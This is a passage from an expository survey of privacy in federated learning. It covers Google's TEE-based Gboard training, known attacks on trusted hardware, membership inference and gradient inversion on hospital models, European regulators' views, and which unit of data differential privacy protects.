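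The guarantee protects a device, which amounts to protecting a person if that person types on only one. Xu and colleagues also trained two of the models, for US English and Spanish, with secure aggregation, which made training notably slower. These runs combined protection from a curious server with protection from outsiders, but the server added the noise after aggregation, so users still had to trust that it did so and that nobody kept the total without noise.

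Phones can add the noise themselves, and Google tried this for a model that helps people select text. The phones added too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee, again because the system could not sample phones at random. Google then turned to hardware to match the accuracy of server-added noise without having to trust the server.

### What a trusted execution environment does

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the chip isolates from everything else on the machine, including its operator's software. Cloud companies normally run programs in virtual machines, which are simulated computers controlled by a program called the hypervisor. Whoever controls the hypervisor can usually read everything in the virtual machines.

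*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how a widely used version from the chip maker AMD prevents this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and it detects tampering when the program next uses the altered memory. It can also prove to someone far away which program is running, which is called remote attestation. When the virtual machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of its initial contents and signs it with a key that traces back to AMD. The remote person checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one they expect. If the program's source code is public and anyone can rebuild it exactly, they can find out which code the fingerprint represents.

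A phone could then send its keyboard text to a computer in Google's data centre and still have grounds to believe that Google's staff cannot read it. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's design. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version already in use for statistics about how people use AI tools. *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, published by a Google group in September 2026, describes the version that trains Gboard models.

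### The 2026 system, step by step

1. An engineer writes the training program in Python. Google puts the program into an access policy, together with the fingerprints of the software allowed to run it, and publishes the policy in a transparency log. This is a public record to which entries can be added but from which nobody can quietly remove one.
2. A phone prepares its training text and fetches an encryption key from a key management service, which itself runs in TEEs. The phone checks that the log contains both the service's software and the access policy.
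3. The phone encrypts the text, ties it to the policy and uploads it. Its part is then over.
4. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the program in a TEE. The key service checks by remote attestation that this TEE runs the software in the policy, and only then releases the decryption keys. The first TEE may pass work to others after checking them in the same way.
5. The program trains in rounds, much as before, but the TEEs now do the calculations that phones used to do. They clip each contribution and add the noise.
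6. Google receives only what the program releases, which should be models with the noise already in them.

The phone checks only the key service, which checks everything else, so the phone can upload today for a computation that starts next week.

Step 6 needs an extra safeguard because an operator who could repeatedly rerun the same round would get the same total with different noise each time and could average the noise away. The key service therefore stores a record of the program's progress. If the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can restart from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, since that would release the round 200 model a second time. Under the published sample policy, the program also stops with an error if it computes a privacy loss above $\rho = 0.58$.

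Sybil attacks also become much less effective. The operator can still submit fake uploads, but the program clips the one real contribution and adds the full amount of noise regardless of what the others contain. Google can keep some parts secret, such as a proprietary step that processes each person's data separately, because the bound on each person's contribution holds whatever that step does.

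### What Google gained

The group at Google compared the two systems by training a Japanese language model with each, for 3,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions. In the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during the 38 days of training, and 8.5 million (24 percent) contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and the remaining 6.5 million received some but never finished it, for instance because the owner unplugged the phone. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable text.

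The old system also favoured phones that were available often, or at hours when few others were. Someone who charged a phone for twenty minutes at lunchtime had less influence on the keyboard than someone who left it plugged in all night. Every upload now counts about equally, but a phone still has to be available once to send its upload.

Having all the data at hand also improves the privacy guarantee, because the program can use every upload once before it reuses any. In another test, on an English model, 11.8 million uploads were enough for about 1,800 rounds, so over 5,000 rounds the program used each phone's data at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The old system could have used the same phone up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds in between, and would have needed nearly twice as much noise to reach $\rho = 0.232$.

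Google then tried English models from the new system on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm of the experiment. The best model had $\rho = 0.215$, against 0.641 for the model in everyday use, a figure Google had adjusted to assume the same noise method. Typing speed and the share of words that people corrected did not change noticeably. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

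At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, where $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 23.03, the two values convert as follows:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = 0.215 + 2\sqrt{0.215 \times 23.03} \approx 4.7$$

$$\varepsilon_{\text{old}} = 0.641 + 2\sqrt{0.641 \times 23.03} \approx 8.3$$

A threefold cut in $\rho$ thus reduces $\varepsilon$ by slightly less than half. Xu and colleagues use a tighter conversion that gives somewhat lower figures, such as 7.31 for $\rho = 0.61$, where the formula above gives 8.1. The definition of DP uses the factor $e^\varepsilon$, which is about 110 for $\varepsilon = 4.7$ and about 4,000 for $\varepsilon = 8.3$, so neither guarantee looks strong if one reads $\varepsilon$ as the typical case. At the middle of the bell curve, however, one person's data makes a result only about 1.2 times likelier under the new system and 1.9 times under the old, even for the worst-placed person.

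These results come from the company that built the system and cover only one configuration per model, and the 0.215 is the best result among several arms. Still, the gain has a clear cause, the even spacing of contributions, so an independent test would probably find a gain too. Model size is a more practical limit. The group has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, far smaller than those behind current chatbots, and expects to need graphics processors inside TEEs for much larger ones.

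### How far to trust the hardware

All of this depends on the chip working as its maker promises. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the operator do not work together. Eichner and colleagues argue that users are safe unless the hardware fails and someone on the operating side tries to exploit the failure. This improves on the old system, in which one dishonest insider with the right access could have skipped adding the noise without anyone outside noticing. However, there are three known ways to weaken the new system's protection.

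Physical access is the most awkward threat because the suspected party owns the machines. Eichner and colleagues include the data-centre operator among their possible attackers but exclude physical attacks, arguing that they take great sophistication and have no known remedy. The first reason is weaker now, because Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* attack reads the traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory using equipment that costs under $1,000. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that the attack compromised encrypted data while a program was running. AMD plans no fix because SEV-SNP is not meant to stop physical attacks.

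Some attacks need only software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, sold as EPYC Milan. Each chip uses a secret seed to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. It scrambles the seed more times for older firmware than for newer, and the scrambling can't be reversed, so a flaw in old firmware should not expose the key for a newer version. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor and extract the seed. They could then forge a valid report for any firmware version. With such a report, a computer without any protection could pass the key service's check and receive the keys to people's text. The attack requires full control of the host machine and the ability to replace its firmware, which a data-centre operator has. It concerns one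 generation of chips, so a key service could avoid it by refusing reports from them.

An operator can also learn about users without breaking any encryption, by observing a TEE from the outside. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026), Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, all at Google, found several such side channels in their own platform. In one example, a query counts which apps people use on which kind of phone. The attacker sends fake uploads for five apps, including Reddit, all on Android, and then lets in one real person's upload. The encrypted message between two TEEs is 190 bytes long if that person uses Reddit on Android, and 217 bytes if they use it on an iPhone, because the message then contains an extra row.

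Google has fixed the leak through message length by padding messages to a random length, and it has proposed a similar remedy for a leak through memory use. Bell-Clark and colleagues list four more channels as open research, including the timing of messages and the pattern in which a program reads its memory. Their attacks concern counting queries, and they do not estimate how much of someone's text an operator could learn during model training. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads each training round uses, but not their contents.

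A successful attack would now do more damage than before, because it would expose the text itself rather than updates from which text can sometimes be recovered. The key service limits how long the text can be decrypted by deleting the keys after a set time, 30 days in the group's example, but Cheu and colleagues say that outsiders cannot verify this. On balance, the new system still looks safer against a careless or curious employee, but less clearly so against a determined operator who can tamper with the hardware.

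### Is it still federated learning?

The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Peter Kairouz, Brendan McMahan and many others, defined FL as a setting in which each client's raw data is "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred", and clients send focused updates for immediate aggregation instead. In Gboard's new system, phones send their encrypted training text to Google, which stores it for days before training on it. Encryption doesn't make the system fit the definition, even if nobody at Google can read the text, because the definition is about where data goes, and a TEE in a Google building has to decrypt the text to train on it.

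The 2024 definition in *Federated Learning in Practice* no longer depends on where the data is. A complete system should let clients keep "full control over their data", over which programs may use it, and over how well those programs anonymise it, and should give users suitable transparency. The group at Google quotes this definition when introducing the 2026 system, which meets much of it. Before a phone uploads text, it can determine which programs will ever be able to read it, and anyone can inspect those programs. This was never true of the server in the old system.

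"Full control" is an overstatement, though, because Google writes both the access policies and the software the phone uses to check them, and the owner can only take part or opt out. The same 2024 paper set a higher goal, in which users choose among individual training tasks or let an organisation they trust choose for them. Eichner and colleagues note that a phone could require an independent auditor's approval before accepting a policy, but that Google's production system did not yet do this. Until it does, the protection depends on outsiders reading the log and the code.

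The old definition was a poor guide to privacy, because the 2018 system satisfied it completely while the server could inspect every update. I would therefore not put much weight on the suspicion that Google changed the definition to fit the product. The dates do make it possible, since *Federated Learning in Practice* already sketched a TEE-based design.

A drawback of the new definition is that it could also cover companies that upload their encrypted records to one shared computer. Eichner and colleagues suggest that TEEs could simplify cross-silo projects in this way, although rival companies would have their own reasons to hesitate. Gboard is still cross-device because its clients are millions of phones, each with one person's text, even though the phones no longer do any of the training.

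## Cross-silo federated learning in hospitals

Unlike a phone that trains Gboard, which holds its owner's text, a hospital in a federation holds the records of thousands of patients, who do not run the training and have no say in who gets the model. Groups of hospitals on several continents have nevertheless trained useful models this way, but they have also faced the legal question of whether a model update is itself patient data. In Sweden, the answer helped to end a project.

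### Too few patients in one place

Glioblastoma is the most common aggressive brain tumour in adults, and half of patients die within about eight months. It is still rare enough that a single hospital sees few cases. According to *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, models often do badly in a hospital whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data, so a good model needs varied data as well as many cases.

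Better diagnosis worsens the shortage of similar patients at each hospital. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, a paper on anal cancer, describes how doctors now sort tumours by genetic profile, which divides a common disease such as lung cancer into rarer ones. A hospital with hundreds of lung cancer patients might have only a dozen with a particular mutation.

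Hospitals could pool their records, but EU law puts health data in a special category with stricter rules, and patients expect confidentiality whatever the law requires. Once a hospital has sent out copies of its records, it has little control over who reads them. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) also mentions cost.

### What the hospitals gained

*Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) provided early support for FL in medicine. During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, 20 institutions trained a model called EXAM on about 16,000 cases. It used a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen a patient would soon need. The study measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had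 the outcome above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The federated model's AUC averaged more than 0.92, which was 16 percent better than that of the models the sites had trained alone, and it was 38 percent better at generalising to patients from other sites.

The second study concerned glioblastoma. Surgeons need to know where the tumour ends, and outlining it on a scan by hand is slow. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline the tumour using data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. It was 33 percent better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part that surgeons target, and 23 percent better at outlining the whole tumour. These percentages cannot be compared with those from the EXAM study, which measured improvement over each site's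 own model. The University of Pennsylvania led the project, which used the open-source software described in *OpenFL*.

*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated and local models for 17,022 patients in 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated learning raised the AUC by an average of 0.0599 for a small neural network and 0.0528 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It raised the AUC by only 0.0018 for logistic regression, perhaps because a single hospital often has enough data to fit such a simple model. The large and statistically significant gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients, the smallest of which had 86.

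Small hospitals thus have the most to gain, but their updates also expose each patient more.

More recent projects put much of their effort into administration. In Canada, the Terry Fox Research Institute leads a platform that connects hospitals through a central hub. The Digital Health Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* (2026) gives the example of a researcher in Vancouver who wants to study breast cancer treatments. The hub receives the names of each hospital's tables, the number of records and the dates they cover, so it can show her that hospitals in Montreal and Toronto have suitable records. She then applies to each hospital separately, and if both approve, her model is sent to the data. The platform is still testing its protections, and its operators write that "federated architecture alone cannot guarantee privacy".

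### Patients, and who might look for them

Patients bear the privacy risk in these projects. The server's operator, the other hospitals and the users of the finished model might each learn something about them.

Membership inference normally requires the attacker to have the patient's record or something close to it. A stranger rarely has a patient's chest X-ray, for example, but a nearby hospital might, because it may have treated the same person.

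Learning that a patient is in the training data does the most harm when all the patients share a diagnosis, because it reveals that diagnosis. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict whether a cancer drug will work.

### Rebuilding a scan from an update

Researchers have reconstructed medical images from model updates. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) shows eye photographs, prostate scans and chest X-rays that attacks recovered. The eye photographs were recovered after as many as 100 rounds of training. These images show that an attack can work under some conditions, so a hospital needs to know whether its own training meets them.

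Valadi and colleagues found that an honest-but-curious server's ability to reconstruct images from a client's update depends heavily on how the client trains. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them. During ordinary training, these layers use the average and spread of the current images, so the image the attacker wants also affects the arithmetic that produced the update, which makes it much harder to work backwards. If the client instead trains with fixed averages from earlier data, the arithmetic becomes simpler. The attack failed against a small object detector called YOLOv8-nano under ordinary training, but recovered faint, recognisable shapes when the detector was trained with fixed averages. The attack failed against two other detectors under both kinds of training.

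The order of operations in a network also affects how much an attack can recover. Valadi and colleagues attacked two versions of an image classifier with the same depth and size, one that rescaled before the main calculation in each block and one that rescaled after it. The attack recovered recognisable images from the first and nothing meaningful from the second. They then attacked five modern networks trained on ordinary photographs at a realistic size, and recovered recognisable structure from only one, Swin-T. Both experiments favoured the attacker, who knew the correct labels and received updates computed from a single image.

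A hospital cannot assume that these results apply to its own scans. Chest X-rays resemble one another far more than holiday photographs do, so an attacker who has seen many X-rays starts with a good guess. Valadi and colleagues measured how much a good guess helps by starting the attack from the true image mixed with varying amounts of noise. The attack succeeded from any starting point on networks that leaked a lot, but on resistant networks the result was only about as good as the guess. A reconstructed X-ray can therefore look convincing because the attacker knew what lungs look like, even though the patient's own tumour is missing. To judge the harm, a hospital would have to check whether the recovered image contains anything specific to that patient.

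Tabular records may be more exposed than scans, because networks for age, blood pressure and laboratory values often begin with a fully connected layer, which Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack exploits. That attack works on single gradients, so hospitals that train for many steps before sharing an update are safer from it.

### Finding a patient in a trained model

All of these attacks need access to a model update. After training, an attacker can target the finished model instead, and it makes no difference whether the hospitals pooled their data or used federated learning.

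Knolle and colleagues measured this risk for each patient in seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that every patient was in the training data of about 100 models. For each patient, they then compared the confidence of the models trained on that patient's record with the confidence of the models trained without it.

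Suppose a woman's X-ray shows pneumonia. Models that trained without it typically put the chance of pneumonia at 73 percent, and models that trained on it say 95 percent. The attack works with log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns these figures into about 1 and 3. If the models in both groups scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC for her record is

$$\hat\theta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3-1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92$$

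where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. In 92 of 100 comparisons, then, a model that saw her X-ray is more confident about it than one that did not. If she has several images, her score is the highest among them, since finding one is enough to know that she was in the data.

On average across all patients, the attack did little better than guessing. But in every dataset it did far better on a small group of patients, in some cases almost perfectly. All of these models would have passed an audit that reported only the average.

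Larger models exposed patients more. On the skin photographs, no patient scored 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with a large network that was also better at diagnosis. The effect was weaker on the much bigger set of chest X-rays. Rare cases were the most exposed. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were about thirteen times as common among the most exposed 1 percent of records as in the whole dataset, although the models were judging breast density and never received the tumour findings. In the emergency-department data, patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common in the exposed group as overall.

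These scores describe a patient's exposure to a well-equipped attacker, who must also estimate what models trained without the patient's record would output. In a more realistic test, Knolle and colleagues attacked two published chest X-ray models using only one other public model, and reached average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. Differences between the two hospitals' X-rays may explain part of this performance, because the patients who were not in one model's training data all came from the other hospital.

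The attacker does not always need the full record. Some patients stayed exposed when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, complaints and vital signs. The same was true for electrocardiograms when the attacker had only one of the twelve signals, the one smartwatches also record.

### Thousands of measurements per patient

Genetic data has few patients and many measurements per patient, which makes it especially risky for privacy. Suppose a hospital has two patients whose activity levels for three genes are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). In both, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. If the hospital shares the sums of products used to compute covariances, an outsider can work out this pattern. The outsider can then tell that someone with levels (1, 1, 1) was not in the data, because twice 1 plus 1 is 3, not 1. Adding a third patient who doesn't fit the pattern would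 prevent this inference, because any record could then be written as a weighted sum of the three patients' records.

*FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for finding patterns in gene activity, shows this effect at a realistic scale. When there were far fewer samples than genes, an attack on the statistics that sites share during training identified members of the training data almost perfectly, and an attack on the released model did much better than guessing. The attack during training weakened sharply as the number of samples approached the number of genes. Adding public data or using fewer genes reduced the privacy risk considerably.

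Differential privacy can also help, but with so few records it greatly reduces accuracy. In 2025 NIST invited researchers to attack federated models trained on soybean genomes, which can stand in for human ones without putting anyone's privacy at risk. Four clients trained a network to predict seed coat colour from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker controlled the server, colluded with one client, and had to say which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 plants. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that won two of the three rounds. It combined seven guessing methods with the model's error on each plant.

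| | No noise | $\varepsilon = 200$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants assigned correctly, of 73 | 39 | 28 | 18 |
| Accomplice's 13 training plants found, with at most 3% false alarms | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the shared model in a separate simulation | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

At $\varepsilon = 10$, the attack did no better than random assignment, which gets about 19 of the 73 right, and the model did little better than random guessing among the four colours, which is right 25 percent of the time. The formal guarantee at $\varepsilon = 200$ is worthless because $e^{200}$ is so large, but the noise still reduced what the attacker found. A simpler attack that used only the model's error failed at this setting, so a hospital that tests its model with one weak attack may wrongly think the model is safe.

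The challenge made the attack easier by having each client train for 100 passes over its data, which makes a network more likely to memorise it. Bertoli notes that real projects use far fewer passes per round. But the accuracy figures come from evenly divided data, and accuracy would probably be lower across hospitals whose patients differ.

Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic about noise, and cite recent work in which models with strong privacy guarantees lost little accuracy. The disagreement is mostly about scale, since their chest X-ray datasets each have more than 60,000 patients. A federation of that size can tolerate noise that would ruin a study of a rare disease at four hospitals.

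### When an update counts as personal data

The legal position depends on whether anyone can identify a person from the numbers. The fullest European treatment is the *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. It is a technical briefing and does not state an official EDPS position.

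The two bodies look for personal data in the training data, the updates and the models. The usual duties apply to the training data on each client, so a hospital needs a legal basis for training on its patients' records even if no data leaves the hospital. For the updates, they ask whether someone could extract information about an individual. They expect extraction to be difficult and often impossible, and to succeed for at most a fraction of the records, but they want the party responsible for the data to assess the risk case by case before the system starts. They apply the same test to the models, and warn against assuming that either updates or models are anonymous. FL therefore adds some paperwork, because hospitals must assess the local models they exchange as well as the final one.

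AEPD and EDPS still see advantages in FL. It fits the legal principle that organisations should share no more data than they need, and a single break-in is unlikely to expose every patient because their data isn't stored in one place.

For finished models, the TechDispatch refers readers to an opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection* explains that a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, including by membership inference, is insignificant and queries do not reveal such data. Knolle and colleagues' results make this test hard to meet. If one patient in a thousand is easy to find, the average likelihood may be insignificant while the likelihood for that patient is not. Data protection law protects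 individuals, so the average seems the wrong figure to rely on.

Britain's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warns in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) that federated learning does not keep personal information out of the output, and suggests combining it with differential privacy.

In 2022 two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to train a joint model to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised them as part of a pilot scheme. It found that each provider appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' data. But it concluded that each would disclose personal data to the other when they combined their results, because either could recover some of it with an invasive and cumbersome attack.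 Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret even between public bodies, and IMY did not examine whether an exception applied.

According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended as a result, although Swedish regulators have since become friendlier to such technologies where the parties assess the risks properly. They present the case as a warning against overestimating reconstruction attacks. That is partly fair, but IMY's summary lists membership inference and model inversion, an attack on the trained model, so evidence that images are hard to rebuild from updates would not have resolved IMY's concerns.

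IMY did not extend its conclusion to other forms of federated learning, and there is good reason not to, since what a hospital can infer about the others depends on how many take part. Two providers can each find the other's contribution by subtracting their own from the total, but with 71 sites and secure aggregation, subtraction leaves only the combined contributions of the other 70.

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates, which is a bigger drawback for hospitals than for phone companies. AEPD and EDPS recommend checking the quality of each client's contribution, for instance by asking for statistics about its data or looking for unusual updates. Looking for unusual updates might reveal a faulty scanner at one hospital, but only if the server can see that hospital's update. A consortium has to decide whether it is more concerned about missing such faults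 or about exposing each hospital's update to the server.

### What practitioners actually use

Research on these attacks seems to have had little influence on how organisations run their projects. Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people between May and September 2025. Ten worked for FL platform providers, seven were researchers and four came from organisations with their own data. Nine of the 21 worked mainly on healthcare.

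Every project relied on legal contracts and a single trusted coordinator, usually the organisation leading the group, though a platform company might share the role. The coordinator recruited members, drew up the contracts, combined the model updates and monitored the system. In larger groups, an "inner circle" of experienced members made most of the decisions, and the other members were content to follow.

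Some interviewees said that their projects did not need privacy technology. The healthcare platform that used none told hospitals that no data left their premises and showed them its accreditations. It also had a specialist in governance and regulation. This approach is persuasive to the lawyers at each hospital, who have to approve the project. Kuo and colleagues found that people within one organisation could disagree about FL because it offered a way past legal limits on data sharing. Some liked it for that reason, while others distrusted it because they cared about the purpose of those limits.

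Intellectual property was a major concern wherever an organisation's data gave it an advantage. The interviewees also worried about fairness, because the member with the least or the worst data tends to gain the most from a shared model, as the small hospitals in Brazil did. Researchers have devised many ways to score and reward contributions, but only one project used any of them, and there academics calculated the scores separately from the network. Organisations instead tended to team up with partners of similar size, ask everyone for about the same amount of data and give everyone the same model.

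Admitting only hospitals of similar size is simple and probably prevents many arguments, but it excludes the hospitals with 86 patients, which federated learning would help most. Similar size also helps privacy because no member's update dominates the average.

Other obstacles were more mundane. Hospital IT departments refused to give outside engineers administrator access, so one team expected to have to travel to some sites. Partners used different names for the same item of data. Rules varied between states or provinces within the same country. Few interviewees mentioned communication overhead, a common topic in FL research.

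### How far a contract protects patients

Hospitals are better suited to contracts than most clients because they have a reputation to lose, their staff already work under duties of confidentiality, and they have little to gain from learning about individual patients elsewhere. A contract may well be enough to protect patients' privacy from the coordinator and the other hospitals if each update draws on many patients and the coordinator does not keep the updates.

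A contract between hospitals gives weaker protection against people who never signed it, such as a hacker who copies the coordinator's files. Having a single coordinator increases this risk because every hospital's updates pass through it. With secure aggregation, the hacker would get only sums of those updates. The view that such technology is unnecessary therefore seems too relaxed where the coordinator stores individual updates.

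A contract also relies on the threat of punishment, which only works if someone can notice the offence. An employee with a copy of the model can use a laptop to test whether a neighbour's record was in the training data. Knolle and colleagues' attack on the published X-ray models needed only one query per record, which would look like ordinary use. Even if the hospitals find out, they pay any penalties to each other, and the patient is not a party to the agreement.

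The contract does help determine who may use the finished model. Knolle and colleagues recommend that hospitals protect vulnerable models with a verifiable method such as differential privacy, with strict access controls, or both. A large federation can add the noise that differential privacy requires and publish its model. In a small federation studying a rare disease, enough noise to protect patients may make the model useless. Restricting access is then the better choice, even though it keeps the model from other hospitals that could use it.

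Several researchers whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed also wanted a way for members to withdraw. If hospitals train their models separately and merge them once, the others can later subtract the departing member's contribution. In ordinary FL, each training round builds on the last, so removing one hospital means starting again. A hospital can leave when its contract allows, but the copies of the model its partners already have will still reflect its patients' data.

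## Whose data is protected: one record, one person or a whole organisation

A differential privacy (DP) guarantee can't be interpreted without knowing which unit of data it protects. Google's best keyboard model from 2026 has a privacy loss of $\rho = 0.215$ for everything one phone contributed. If a hospital reported the same figure for a single chest X-ray, its patients would have much weaker protection, because one patient may have thirty X-rays, and the hospital as a whole would have almost none.

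### What may differ between two datasets

The definition of DP compares two neighbouring datasets, which are identical except for one unit. In federated learning the full dataset is a list $D = (D_1, \dots, D_K)$, with one part for each of the $K$ clients. The unit determines how far a neighbour $D'$ may differ from it:

- Under record-level DP, $D$ and $D'$ differ in one record of one client.
- Under user-level DP, they differ in all the records of one person, whichever clients hold them.
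- Under client-level DP, they differ in everything that one client holds.

| Unit | Phone keyboard | Hospitals | Rival manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | One typed message | One scan | The measurements of one part |
| User | All of one person's messages | All of one patient's records, in every hospital | Often nobody, since the data describe machines |
| Client | All the messages on one phone | One hospital's whole archive | One company's whole dataset |

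In federated learning on phones, a user who types on only one device is the same as a client, so researchers who work on phones rarely need to distinguish the two. A hospital is one client with data on thousands of people. A factory's data may not involve users at all, so the choice is between protecting the data about a single part and protecting the whole company's data.

Client-level DP is the strictest of the three for data that sits with one client, since hiding a hospital's whole archive also hides each scan in it. It does not fully protect a patient who has been to three hospitals, because hiding any one archive does not hide the patient's scans in the other two.

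Neighbouring datasets can also differ in two ways. In one version, a unit is present in $D$ and absent from $D'$, which hides whether it took part. In the other, $D'$ contains a different unit in its place, which hides what it holds. The second version suits organisations better, because their partners usually know who has joined. However, it needs twice the noise for the same guarantee, because replacing a client can change the sum of the clipped updates by $2C$, where $C$ is the clipping bound, while removing one changes it by at most $C$.

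### The price of hiding a whole client

The noise that hides a client has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ on the sum of $n$ clipped updates, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier, and so $\sigma C / n$ on their average. In the test on an English keyboard model in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, $\sigma = 5.16$ was enough for $\rho = 0.232$ over 5,000 rounds. The same multiplier gives, for a round of 6,500 phones and for a round of ten companies,

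$$\frac{5.16\,C}{6{,}500} \approx 0.0008\,C \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{5.16\,C}{10} \approx 0.52\,C$$

The second figure understates the effect of the noise, because $C$ limits the length of the whole update while noise is added to each parameter separately. The smallest Gboard networks that Xu and colleagues describe have 2.4 million parameters, so an update of length $C$ changes a typical parameter by about $C/\sqrt{2{,}400{,}000}$, or $0.00065\,C$. The noise is about as large as that change with 6,500 phones, and about 800 times as large with ten companies.

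This illustrates a single round. Over a whole run, changes that keep pointing the same way add up while much of the noise cancels, so a model can still learn when the noise in each round is as large as the signal. A run also uses up privacy, however, and here the companies are at a second disadvantage. In the keyboard test, a phone took part in at most three of the 5,000 rounds, whereas a company normally takes part in all of them. If the server draws fresh noise each time, a client that joins $T$ rounds has a total privacy loss of

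$$\rho = \frac{T}{2\sigma^2}$$

At $\sigma = 5.16$, only 100 rounds give each company a privacy loss of $\rho \approx 1.9$, which is about $\varepsilon = 11$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. To keep $\rho$ at 0.232 over 100 rounds, the companies would need $\sigma \approx 14.7$, and the noise on the average would be about $1.5\,C$.

Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, tested client-level DP with 96 silos. An image network of about 500,000 parameters, trained from scratch, did no better than guessing. They then froze networks already trained on public data and had the silos train only a final layer of 66 parameters. After ten rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.99$, this layer kept 85 percent of its noise-free accuracy on images and 81 percent on text.

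Those percentages make the result look somewhat better than it is, because both tasks had only two classes and guessing gets about half the answers right. The noise cut accuracy from 97 to 83 percent on images and from 94 to 76 percent on text, which removed roughly 30 and 40 percent of the improvement over guessing. The $\varepsilon$ of 0.99 applies only to an observer who sees totals for whole groups of silos. A coordinator who receives the individual updates of one group sees less noise and can learn more. Still, the experiment shows that client-level DP can work with about a hundred organisations if they train very few parameters.

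### Why random sampling helps phones more than silos

If a server secretly picks one client in a hundred for a round, and the round's $\varepsilon$ is small to begin with, doubt about who took part cuts that $\varepsilon$ to roughly a hundredth. Researchers call this privacy amplification by sampling.

When every silo joins every round, there is no doubt about who took part, so sampling adds no privacy. Ten companies could pick five at random to train in each round, but this would cut $\varepsilon$ only by about half, and each round would lose half of the data. The selection would also be hard to keep secret, because a large member's absence can be visible in the global model.

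Google does not yet count this gain in Gboard's guarantee, because the operator of the 2026 system can see which uploads each round uses. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* suggests hiding the selection, either by shuffling the uploads in a way outsiders can check or by fetching more uploads than the program needs. The same noise would then give a smaller $\rho$.

Sampling works well inside a silo. A hospital with 50,000 scans can secretly draw 500 of them for each training step, or one in a hundred. If the unit of protection is a single record, the hospital has the large numbers and random sampling that make differential privacy practical on phones.

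### Letting each hospital protect its own records

In *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) argue that the record is usually the right unit to protect when the clients are organisations. Privacy law mostly protects patients, customers and students, and the names of the participating institutions may be public anyway. Client-level DP greatly reduces accuracy when there are few clients, and hiding an organisation's whole archive may be unnecessary. Client-level DP also tends to set one $\varepsilon$ for every silo, although silos in different states may face different rules. Kuo and colleagues found support for this last reason in their interviews, where projects had most often failed while clients were negotiating over matters such as cost, incentives and their differing privacy requirements.

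Liu and colleagues therefore use silo-specific record-level DP, in which silo $k$ chooses its own $(\varepsilon_k, \delta_k)$. The procedure meets the definition if, for every $k$, silo $k$'s final model is $(\varepsilon_k, \delta_k)$-differentially private with respect to the records in $D_k$. One hospital might choose $\varepsilon = 1$ and another $\varepsilon = 5$.

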